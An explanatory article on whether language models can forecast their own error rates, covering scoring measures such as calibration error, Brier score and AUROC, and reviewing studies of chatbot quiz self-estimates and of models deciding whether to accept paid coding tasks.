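# Can language models forecast their own error rates over a set of tasks?

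## What it means to forecast an error rate, and how a forecast is scored

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that answers questions and carries out tasks by producing text. These systems make mistakes, and people who rely on one need some idea of how many. They can grade a sample of its work by hand or ask the model itself. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on whether the model's own assessment is reliable. Metacognition is psychologists' term for monitoring and judging one's own thinking. Much of that research, including the 2022 work of Kadavath and colleagues on whether a model knows an answer, considers one question at a time. Forecasting an error rate over a whole set of tasks raises additional problems.

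Suppose a company's support team is about to hand a model 1,000 customer tickets and asks it beforehand how many it will get wrong. The tickets come from a larger population, perhaps everything that customers send in over a month, and that population is the task distribution. The model's error rate is the share of tasks from it that the model gets wrong:

error rate = tasks wrong ÷ tasks attempted = 1 − accuracy

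If 400 of the 1,000 tickets go wrong, the error rate is 40% and the accuracy is 60%. The model's self-forecast is the figure it gave the team beforehand. The team uses it to decide how many people to keep free for repairs, which depends on the total number of errors, and which tickets those people should open first, which depends on which tickets are more likely to be wrong.

### Three ways to ask

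The obvious way to get a forecast is to ask the model for the total. Studies differ a good deal in how much information the model has when it makes the forecast. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had chatbots pick the winners of a week's American football games and then estimate how many picks would be correct, so each chatbot had already seen every game and its own picks. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave the model only a description of a dataset and of the outcome to predict, and it had to guess its own score without seeing any rows.

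The team could instead go ticket by ticket. For each task i the model states a probability cᵢ that it will succeed, its stated confidence, and the average over all N tasks serves as the forecast:

forecast accuracy = (1/N) Σ cᵢ

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) collected in-advance estimates for 1,140 Python programming tasks. For each task, the model gave its probability of success before trying it. The model saw each task in full, but it never saw the whole set and nobody asked it for a total.

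A domain profile gives more detail than a single total by listing an estimated accuracy for each subject or type of task. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models for profiles over 20 exam subjects and varied the information each model could see. At one level, the models had no history. At another, they had a record of 50 past questions with comments from a simulated user, who was sometimes mistaken. At the top level, they were given their measured accuracies, and all 18 copied them correctly, so trouble with reporting numbers does not explain bad profiles at the lower levels. A profile can be converted into a total once the mix of tasks is known. A model with 80% accuracy on billing tickets and 40% on technical ones will get 60% overall if the two kinds are equally common, and 50% if three-quarters of the tickets are technical.

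These methods can give different forecasts, and in people they often do. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) predicted and then found a systematic difference between how sure people are of single answers and how many answers they think they got right, which they called the confidence-frequency effect. A language model's forecast also depends on what the model is shown. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, smaller models' guesses from a description were unrelated to how well they later predicted. GPT-4o's guesses were related to its performance, but a better signal was how widely its predictions spread once it had predicted the outcome for every row. That spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in its performance across datasets and could be computed without the correct answers.

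### Two forecasters, one set of tickets

In the earlier example, the model gets 600 of the 1,000 tickets right. Forecaster A gives the model a 60% chance of getting each ticket right. Forecaster B gives it a 90% chance on each ticket it later gets right and a 70% chance on each it later gets wrong. Which forecaster scores better depends on which of the usual measures is used.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
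|---|---|---|
| Forecast number right | 600 | 820 |
| Forecast number wrong | 400 | 180 |
| Overestimation | 0 | 22 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.34 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.202 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Overestimation is the simplest of them:

overestimation = forecast accuracy − measured accuracy

A negative value means underestimation. The subtraction works for a total, an average or a single line of a domain profile, but any grading errors affect the result. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) had to revise a study of four models after finding that the automatic grader had marked many correct answers wrong because they appeared inside longer sentences. Fixing this raised the models' accuracies by 3 to 13 points, so an accuracy forecast that looked 13 points too high under the old grades could have been exactly right.

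Calibration asks for more than a correct total. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the tasks to which it gives probability p, a share p succeeds:

P(success | stated confidence = p) = p

Calibrated estimates always average out to the right total, but the reverse fails. Someone who gave 100% to half the tickets and 20% to the other half would also average 60%, and would be badly miscalibrated if both halves succeeded equally often. The expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on this. It sorts the tasks into K bins by stated confidence and compares, in each bin k, the share of successes aₖ with the mean confidence mₖ, weighting by the number of tasks nₖ:

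ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − mₖ|

All of A's estimates fall in one bin, where the average estimate and the success rate are both 60%, so its ECE is zero. B's estimates fall in two bins. In the upper bin, B estimates 90% and every ticket succeeds, a gap of 0.1. In the lower bin, it estimates 70% and every ticket fails, a gap of 0.7. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the tickets gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. This is larger than B's 22-point overestimate of the overall success rate because B's estimates are too low for the successes and too high for the failures, and these errors partly cancel in the plain average.

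One weakness of the ECE is that it depends on how the analyst bins the estimates. With only two bins, split at 50%, all of B's estimates would fall in the same bin and its ECE would drop to 0.22, even though its forecasts had not changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats the ECE as a secondary measure partly for this reason, and partly because a constant forecast, such as forecaster A's, can get an excellent ECE just by matching the overall success rate.

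The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared distance between each stated probability and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and a forecaster who gives 50% to everything scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really holds. A scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and B scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.202. B does better despite its worse ECE because the Brier score penalizes miscalibration but also rewards separating the tickets, and B's reward is slightly larger than its penalty.

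Discrimination is that separating ability on its own. The standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), looks at every pair made of one success and one failure and counts how often the success got the higher estimate:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (successes × failures)

There are 600 × 400 = 240,000 such pairs. B orders them all correctly and scores 1, while A ties on all of them and scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. Only the order counts, so B could halve all its estimates and still score 1. For comparison, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions.

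Suppose the support team has time to check 400 tickets. A's estimates don't help it choose which ones, so it may as well pick at random, and it will find about 160 of the 400 errors. If it starts with the tickets that have B's lowest estimates, it will find all 400. But a manager who saw only B's total would have planned for 180 errors and had too few staff to handle the rest. Predicting the overall error rate and ranking the tasks are separate skills, and ranking is harder to add afterwards. Anyone with a few graded tickets can correct B's numbers, but A's have no ranking information to recover. Cacioli makes a similar point with two invented models, where the one with the better ECE has confidence scores that are useless for deciding which answers to trust.

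In real models too, calibration can improve without discrimination improving. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years and asked each how confident it was after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in the newer models. Discrimination improved on simulated customer service but not on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, where it got worse in some of the latest models.

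In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to recognise an author's age from a piece of writing. DeepSeek V4 closely resembled Forecaster A, giving a confidence of about 88% almost regardless of the question, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Three other models were more confident when they were wrong, so sorting their answers by confidence would do worse than a random order unless someone noticed and reversed it.

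Discrimination also depends on whether the model states its confidence before or after answering. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.50 on mathematics problems before solving them and 0.79 after producing an answer. The gain on factual questions was small. Good discrimination between questions within a test also doesn't guarantee that a model can rank whole tests by its accuracy on them. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), the larger of two Qwen3 models had better calibration and discrimination on single items but was worse at ranking whole tasks by its own accuracy.

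### Why more tasks do not cure a bias

It is tempting to think that 1,000 estimates must average out to something sensible. Part of the error does average out. Write each stated confidence as

cᵢ = pᵢ + b + eᵢ

where pᵢ is the real chance of success, b is an error common to all the tasks, and eᵢ is noise peculiar to task i. If the noise is independent from task to task, with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over N tasks has a standard deviation of 20/√N, which is 2 points for 100 tasks and about 0.6 for 1,000. The shared term b comes through untouched. Forecaster B could rate a million such tickets and its total would still be 22 points too high.

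The shared term seems to be large in practice. Barkan and colleagues used 1,140 programming tasks, enough for noise of this kind to nearly vanish, and found that every model's average forecast was above its true success rate. Ren and colleagues saw a related pattern when models gave the probability of an outcome, such as whether a patient has diabetes. On many datasets the probabilities were either too high or too low along the whole scale, though their order was still fairly good. Because the bias can go in either direction, it is too simple to describe the models as overconfident.

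A team with old graded tickets could measure b and subtract it, but this correction depends on the next batch resembling the last. Suppose the next month's tickets are harder and the model gets only 300 of 1,000 right, while B still gives 90% to successes and 70% to failures. B's average is now 76%, which is 46 points too high, and subtracting last month's 22 points leaves an error of 24. Forecaster A, which was perfectly calibrated last month, is now off by 30 points.

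*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proposes another repair, tested mostly on image classifiers. The method finds a confidence threshold on old graded data, then predicts accuracy on new data as the share of cases above that threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it predicts exactly 60% accuracy for B in the first month and exactly 30% in the second. This works because the tickets B rates at 90% are still successes. If B had also given 90% to failures among the harder tickets, the method would have failed. The paper proves that no method can avoid this problem in general without some assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

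Some changes of distribution harm a model's calibration more than others. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a family of decision models for European languages, reports that the gap between confidence and accuracy varied with the kind of task, but varied hardly more than expected by chance when the same items were put in different languages. A company that has checked its model on German tickets therefore has some reason to trust the check for Danish tickets, but much less reason to trust it for contracts.

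### How far chance moves the measured accuracy

Even a perfect forecaster will miss by a few points, since the measured accuracy itself moves about. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions. If the long-run accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

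standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 100 tasks at 60%, the standard error is about 5 points, and a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from roughly 50% to 70%. For 1,000 tasks, the standard error is 1.5 points and the interval runs from 57% to 63%. So B's miss of 22 points cannot be bad luck, but a miss of 4 points on 100 tasks is no evidence against a forecaster.

Some of this randomness remains even when the model has seen the exact tasks, because it may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Miller considers tasks on which the model's probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1. In this case, two-thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the answers and one-third from the choice of tasks. With 100 such tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points if the tasks are newly drawn and about 4 if they are fixed.

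The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but they often come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times what the formula gives. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) argues that a benchmark drawn from only two to ten sources contains very few independent draws, however many problems it lists. The formula is also unreliable on small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it for fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a model gets 30 out of 30 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

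Sampling error affects domain profiles most because they divide the tasks into small groups. If 1,000 tickets are spread evenly over 20 subjects, each subject has 50, and the standard error is 7 points at 60% accuracy. Yin and colleagues score profiles on sessions of 50 questions and include any subject with at least two graded answers. With two answers, the measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so a model that forecast its long-run accuracy perfectly would still lose marks.

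### What a self-forecast has to beat

A correct forecast of 60% is less impressive if the model also got 60% last month. Weather forecasters have long dealt with this problem by comparing their forecasts with naive ones, such as the long-run average for the date. Three naive forecasts suit language models.

The crudest baseline is a constant guess. A guess of 50% would miss the support team's total by 10 points, which is closer than Forecaster B came. When Yin and colleagues asked models for profiles without any history, 4 of the 18 did worse than guessing 50% for every subject.

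The model's past average is a harder baseline to beat, but it is available only if someone has graded the model's earlier work. Forecaster A only repeats this average 1,000 times, so its perfect total gives the team no information that wasn't already in the records. B's Brier score of 0.202 is about 16% better than A's 0.24, and this improvement is a fairer measure of B's worth than its perfect AUROC or its poor total. In the same experiments by Yin and colleagues, one overall average of past feedback described 14 of the 18 models better than statistical methods that kept a separate estimate for each subject. An average may not carry over to new work, however. When Ren and colleagues had models predict different columns of the same dataset, only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's performance was between datasets, and the rest was between columns within a dataset.

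Other models' results on the same tasks can also be used to forecast a model's errors. If four models have failed a ticket, a fifth probably will too, and we can predict this without asking the fifth model. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) builds such forecasts from earlier models' results and the new model's record on a small reference set, though they lose most of their predictive power on some unfamiliar kinds of task. *PredictaBoard* (2025) supplies trained outside predictors, called assessors, as baselines for the same purpose. An outside predictor can be more accurate than the model itself. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge whether answers were right, and Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers more accurately than Llama3-70B did.

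*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tries to control for shared difficulty. It scores each question by how many of three other models solved it, then compares a model's successes and failures only among questions with the same score. Stated confidence still separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models, and estimates that also used the model's own past record reached 0.79. Some of that separation may still reflect difficulty, since three other models allow only four possible scores and two questions with the same score may not be equally hard.

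## Guessing a total score before and after a quiz

A quiz is a simple way to test self-forecasting. Someone guesses how many questions they will get right, answers them, and then guesses how many they got right. If nobody reveals the answers in between, any improvement in the second guess must come from taking the quiz. Cash and colleagues ran such tests on people and chatbots between November 2023 and March 2025.

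Two of the five studies were about public events and asked for only one estimate of the total score, after the picks but before the events. In the football study, 502 people got 60.6% of games right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% and estimated 65.7%. For the 2024 Academy Awards, 106 people picked the winners in nine categories, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra did the same 15 times each. People averaged 3.7 correct picks and estimated 4.3. ChatGPT averaged 5.2 and estimated 5.8, and Gemini averaged 6.1 and estimated 6.1. Except for Bard, the chatbots estimated their totals about as accurately as people did, or more accurately.

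In the other three studies, people and chatbots guessed their total scores both before and after the quiz. In one, 164 people tried to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches, and two chatbots did so 30 times each. Another had 22 trivia questions about whether a number was above or below a given value, such as whether more than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The last had 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as which sports teams had the better grades, based on data that nobody could look up. In each of these last two studies, 110 people took the quiz, and four chatbots took it 100 times each.

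| Task | Participant | Guess before | Actual score | Guess after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
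| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

All of these models were old by the end of 2026, and some more recent ones underestimate themselves, so these numbers are not a reliable guide to a current chatbot's guesses. After the quiz, people lowered their average guess on all three tasks. The chatbots raised theirs in eight cases out of ten, and only Haiku lowered its guesses. Lower guesses were not always better. On the trivia questions, people's final guess averaged 9.7 correct answers out of 22, below the 11 they could expect from tossing a coin.

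### Twenty sketches

The failure to revise is clearest in the sketch task. Five amateur artists had 20 seconds to draw each word, and each participant saw 25 drawings by one of them. The first five were practice, and participants were told the right answer to each. They then guessed how many of the next 20 they would get right. For each of those 20, they named the sketch and gave the probability that their answer was correct, without feedback. At the end they estimated their total. Participants had 15 seconds per sketch and earned small bonuses for correct answers and accurate estimates.

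Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would recognise 10 of the 20 sketches, recognised about one, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. ChatGPT-4 recognised the sketches as well as people did. It overestimated its score by less than one sketch before the quiz and by about three and a half afterwards.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, so Cash and colleagues also measured how far each guess was from the participant's own score in either direction. ChatGPT's average miss grew from 1.5 to 3.7 sketches and Gemini's from 9.1 to 13.5, while people's shrank from 3.0 to 2.4.

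People's average guess fell only slightly after the quiz, from 13.1 to 12.9 sketches, and a poster by Cash and colleagues reports the drop as statistically insignificant. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article by Bittel, quotes Cash's illustration of a larger revision, in which people predict 18 correct answers, get 15 and afterwards say 16. The average miss, meaning the gap between a person's guess and their score, is better evidence that people learned something. It shrank by 0.6 sketches, but it could have shrunk by at most 0.2 if everyone had lowered their guess by the same 0.2. People must have revised by different amounts, and on the whole toward their own scores.

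None of the chatbots' improvements passes this test. Claude Sonnet 3.5's average miss on the trivia questions fell by 0.7, but its average guess rose by almost 1, so raising every guess by the same amount would have been enough. The same is true of Haiku's two improvements and of people's improvement on the university questions. The evidence that people can monitor themselves in a quiz like this therefore comes mostly from the sketches.

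### The hard-easy effect

Gemini's first guess of 10 out of 20 is less odd than its second. Someone who doesn't know how hard a quiz will be has good reason to guess near the middle, and that guess will be much too high if the quiz turns out to be very hard. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, describe what psychologists call the hard-easy effect, in which people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones.

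It doesn't take any vanity to produce it. Suppose a forecaster usually scores 70% and gives equal weight to that record and to an impression of the new quiz:

estimate = ½ × usual score + ½ × impression of this quiz

Suppose also that the impressions are correct on average.

| Quiz | Actual accuracy | Estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Ordinary | 70% | 70% | 0 |
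| Easy | 90% | 80% | −10 points |

The estimates change half as much as the accuracies do. Keeping estimates close to the usual score is sensible if any single impression is unreliable, but a researcher who tested this forecaster only on hard quizzes would call it overconfident. A finding that models overestimate themselves therefore means little until we know how hard the questions were.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested for the effect in 11 models. They averaged the models' confidence in single answers rather than asking them to guess a total score. Across all the question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were too confident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and not confident enough on easy science questions and reading passages. OpenAI's o3, for example, got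 98% of the reading questions right with an average confidence of 76%.

Science questions and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval in which little besides difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability is calculated from American life tables. Between the one-year and 20-year margins, the models' average confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the real probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose a little over half as much as the real probability, much as it did for the invented forecaster.

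The models behind this average differed widely. Michael and colleagues calculated how much overestimation rises with each point of difficulty. The slope is 0 if a model's confidence falls by one point for each point of difficulty, and 1 if its confidence doesn't change. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly depended on whether an answer had to be within one year or twenty years of the correct one. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, and the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17. The reasoning models' average confidence of 53.5% was very close to their average score of 54.2%.

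Some of this success may come from memory, since life tables are public. Half of o3's LifeEval answers, and about 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed strong signs of recall from the actual tables. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only answers without such signs, though that left fewer than 50 questions for each of these three models. Difficulty is also easy to judge in LifeEval, because each question states the margin, and one year is clearly harder than twenty. The difficulty of an exam question is less obvious. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success.

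### Guessing without answering

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked models to estimate their total scores on sets of ten multiple-choice questions. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level, and the design followed one that Moore and Healy had used with people. In one version, the model answered the ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it saw the same questions but only estimated how many it could answer, and the researchers collected its answers separately.

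Estimates made after answering changed little with difficulty. Llama-3-8B got 73.5% of the high-school biology questions right and estimated 85.5%. On expert physics, its accuracy was 39 points lower, at 34.4%, but its estimate was only about 4 points lower, at 81.1%. When it estimated its physics score without answering the questions, it gave 53.3%, still too high but much closer.

The contrast was even larger for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard. It got 36% right in both versions, but it estimated 78% after answering and 25% without answering. On an easier set, where it got 74% right, the two estimates were 78% and 75%.

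Leaving out the answers reduced the calibration error of all three main models. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, the error fell from 39 to 14 points for Claude 3 Sonnet, from 25 to 15 for Llama-3-70B and from 18 to 13 for GPT-4o. (The paper's summary column swaps the averages for Claude and GPT-4o, which makes GPT-4o's gain look the largest.) But the improvement came on hard questions. On college biology, where Claude and Llama-3-70B got about 90% right, the error rose from 8 to 17 points for Claude and from 5 to 17 for Llama. Lowering every estimate would have much the same result, because it would correct overoptimistic estimates and make the others worse. GPT-4o is a partial exception, because its estimates without answers also followed difficulty more closely.

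### What a missing revision shows

Cash and colleagues think the chatbots failed to revise their guesses because they lack the cues that people get from the experience of doing a task. Psychologists distinguish these cues, such as how easily an answer came to mind, from cues in the task itself, such as a badly drawn sketch. Chatbots can learn from text which tasks tend to be hard, but on this view they have no experience of struggling with one. In the Psychonomic Society's podcast interview *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Oppenheimer describes a person who finishes the sketches remembering that number 3 was a complete mystery and number 17 was simple. Those memories can help the person make a better second guess, even without knowing any of the correct answers.

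Missing feedback alone does not explain why Gemini didn't lower its estimate, because people weren't told which of their answers were wrong either. People could rely on the drawings, the memory of hesitating, and perhaps the memory of running out of time. Gemini had the drawings, its 20 answers, and the probability it had given each one, all still in the conversation. Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.79 for people, although Gemini's figure is uncertain because it got so few sketches right. The models had some information about which answers were good, but their estimates of the total still moved in the wrong direction.

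The practice round also weakens the charitable reading, because participants did get feedback there. If Gemini was as bad at the five practice sketches as at the other 20, about four-fifths of its runs would have begun with five failures in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a few trials, adds one success and one failure to the record. After five failures, it gives a success rate of 1/7, or about 3 sketches out of 20, whereas Gemini's average first guess was 10. Five sketches aren't much to learn from, and experiments on coding tasks have since tested how models revise their estimates after longer runs of explicit successes and failures.

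Doing a task can still help a language model judge its answers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence in single answers before and after the model produces them, with 1,800 samples in each subject area. In nearly all settings, the later confidence was better calibrated and better at predicting which answers were correct. The gains were mostly modest and, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Beyond Calibration*, largest in mathematics, where the working can expose a mistake. Naming a sketch involves no such working. The AUROC on the sketches is also weak evidence of self-monitoring, because ChatGPT's confidence in the different words had a correlation of 0.88 with people's. A model could produce similar ratings by identifying which drawings anyone would find hard to read.

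The second guess was usually higher than the first, whereas a lack of self-monitoring would only explain an unchanged guess. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests a reason for the increase. Researchers presented each of the four options of a multiple-choice question as the answer and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 135% and 243% when the answer appeared to come from the user, and to between 198% and 315% when it appeared to be the model's own. A chatbot that has just named 20 sketches can see its own 20 answers, and a bias toward them would raise its estimate of its score however bad they were.

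Cash and colleagues' design can't separate this bias from an inability to recognise bad answers. A study could do so by showing the chatbot the same sketches and answers, but attributing the answers to someone else. If its estimate then fell to two or three out of 20, the chatbot could recognise that the answers were bad, and had overrated them because they were its own.

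## Predicting success on coding tasks and deciding which to accept

A model's estimate of its own success matters more when someone has to decide whether a task is worth attempting than it did in the quizzes, where nothing depended on it. A failed attempt can be worse than no attempt. Barkan and colleagues studied this with programming tasks. They asked models for estimates before single tasks, let them accept or decline paid work, and tracked their estimates during long repair jobs.

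### Estimates before a single attempt

The 1,140 Python problems used for the single estimates came from the BigCodeBench collection. Each problem describes a function and gives an example of its use, and automatic tests check the code that the model writes. When the researchers asked for an estimate, they told the model not to solve the problem yet. They warned that it might have to do so later, and that failing then would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had the model write the function.

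All of the Llama, GPT and Claude models overestimated their success rates despite the warning, though most had an AUROC above 0.5. GPT-4.1 is an extreme case. If it attempted every task that it rated above 50%, it would attempt all of them, according to a calculation by Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a companion post to the paper.

The researchers also ranked the models in each family by general capability. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no better at predicting their own success. In the Claude family, each more capable model overestimated its success less than the one ranked below it, and AUROC tended to rise with capability, although most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

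The fall in overestimation is the weaker of these two signs of progress, because a model family can improve on this measure just by getting better at programming. For example, a model that always forecasts 90% overestimates by 50 points if it solves 40% of the tasks, but by 30 points if it solves 60%. AUROC, the measure of discrimination, doesn't have this problem. But in July 2025, Barkan and colleagues converted the estimates into simulated profits, adjusting the mix of tasks so that every model had the same success rate, and found that the more capable Claude models earned no more than the others, so the evidence that discrimination is improving is weak.

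The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that use it, because a model could otherwise solve the problem first and then report how well it had gone instead of predicting its success. The experiment therefore measures a first impression, since the model had to reply with only a percentage, without the reasoning it would use in ordinary work. A model might give a better estimate if it could think about a problem's difficulty, even without solving it.

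The AUROCs are also hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the outcomes were. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* lists this as a limitation, since the easy and hard problems in BigCodeBench may be difficult for anyone to tell apart. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so chance may have decided many of the outcomes. Suppose a model has a 70% probability of success on half the problems and a 30% probability on the other half. A forecaster who knew these probabilities would have an AUROC of only 0.70. Nobody has measured how well human programmers would do on the same problems.

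### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor. The researchers offered it nine BigCodeBench problems, one after another. For each, it stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. When it accepted, it wrote the code, earning $1 if the code passed every test and losing $1 if it didn't. The offers, decisions, code, results and running profit all stayed in the conversation.

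With a probability of success p, the expected profit from accepting is

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

Suppose a contractor earns $1 for completing a task successfully, loses $1 for failing, and gets nothing for declining. To make the most money on average, the contractor should accept a task only when its probability of success, p, is above 50%. With a reward r and a penalty c, the cut-off is c/(r + c), so a $3 penalty would raise it to 75%.

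Half of the contracts were solvable, which gives a simple formula for the average profit:

profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A contractor with perfect foresight accepts every solvable contract and no others. It earns $1 on half the offers and nothing on the rest, an average of 50 cents per offer. The table shows what other policies would earn on 100 contracts.

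| Policy | Solvable accepted (of 50) | Unsolvable accepted (of 50) | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50 | 50 | $0.00 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | $0.00 |
| Accept half at random | 25 | 25 | $0.00 |
| Accept half, with slight discrimination | 30 | 20 | $0.10 |
| Perfect foresight | 50 | 0 | $0.50 |

Declining more work helps only if the model's estimates can already distinguish some unsolvable contracts from solvable ones.

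GPT-4.1's estimates were slightly useful for distinguishing the tasks it would fail from those it would solve. In the companion post, Barkan and colleagues found that, on a mix of tasks of which half were solvable, a cut-off of 97% would have earned GPT-4.1 the most, about 10 cents per contract. For an ROC curve of the usual bowed shape, that profit corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. All of the useful information was in the differences between very high estimates.

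Even with the best cut-off, the models in the post beat chance only when the share of solvable tasks was in a middle range. Other figures in the post imply that, for many models, a solvable task was only about twice as likely as an unsolvable one to get the model's highest rating. If half the tasks are solvable, about two in three attempts at top-rated tasks succeed. If a quarter are solvable, about two in five succeed, and the contractor does better by declining everything. When nearly every task is solvable, it is hard to do better than accepting everything.

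### How the contracts were chosen

To make every model's chance of success 50%, Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 problems that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They then used every possible order of nine solvable and unsolvable contracts, which gives 2⁹ = 512 sequences. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the sequences, so these two models got substitutes for any problem where their own result differed.)

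In this design, a run of successes or failures has no bearing on whether the next problem is solvable, because at every point exactly half of the sequences continue with a solvable problem. A contractor can learn from its results that it has been too optimistic in general, but it can't profit from guessing that a run is about to end.

It also makes the experiment a poor test of whether a model can predict its own performance in particular. The researchers left out the 676 problems on which the models' results differed. On the rest, the models all had the same result, so a model that could predict which problems are hard for language models in general could have predicted every result without any information about its own strengths.

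### What the models learned

GPT-4.1's average estimate and acceptance rate barely changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat. Its acceptance rate fell sharply, to about half by the fifth offer, and its profit rose.

Discrimination doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly with experience and Sonnet 3.5's did not. Sonnet 3.5 already had some ability to rank the contracts, and it began to use that ability by declining more of them. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made large gains in profit with only slight gains in AUROC. More capable models generally learned more from their results, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, and the AUROC of several smaller models fell.

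By the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 50%, and Barkan and colleagues count this as continuing overconfidence. As a forecast for these contracts it was certainly too high. But eight results are not much evidence, and a sensible forecaster would combine them with what it believed before. Suppose a model starts with an estimate of 85% and treats that belief as equal to a record of m earlier tasks. After four successes and four failures, its new estimate should be

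(0.85m + 4) ÷ (m + 8)

The estimate falls to 57% if m is 2 and to 69% if m is 10, and it is still 82% if m is 100. A model can therefore take its failures into account and remain well above 50%. GPT-4.1's estimates are harder to defend because they hardly changed, which only a very long record of earlier successes would have justified.

Sonnet 3.5 may also deserve less credit than its profits suggest. The researchers told every model that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that it should be more judicious afterwards. Sonnet 3.5 may have worked out from its results that its estimates were too high, or just followed this advice after its first failure. Repeating the sequences without the advice would help to separate these explanations.

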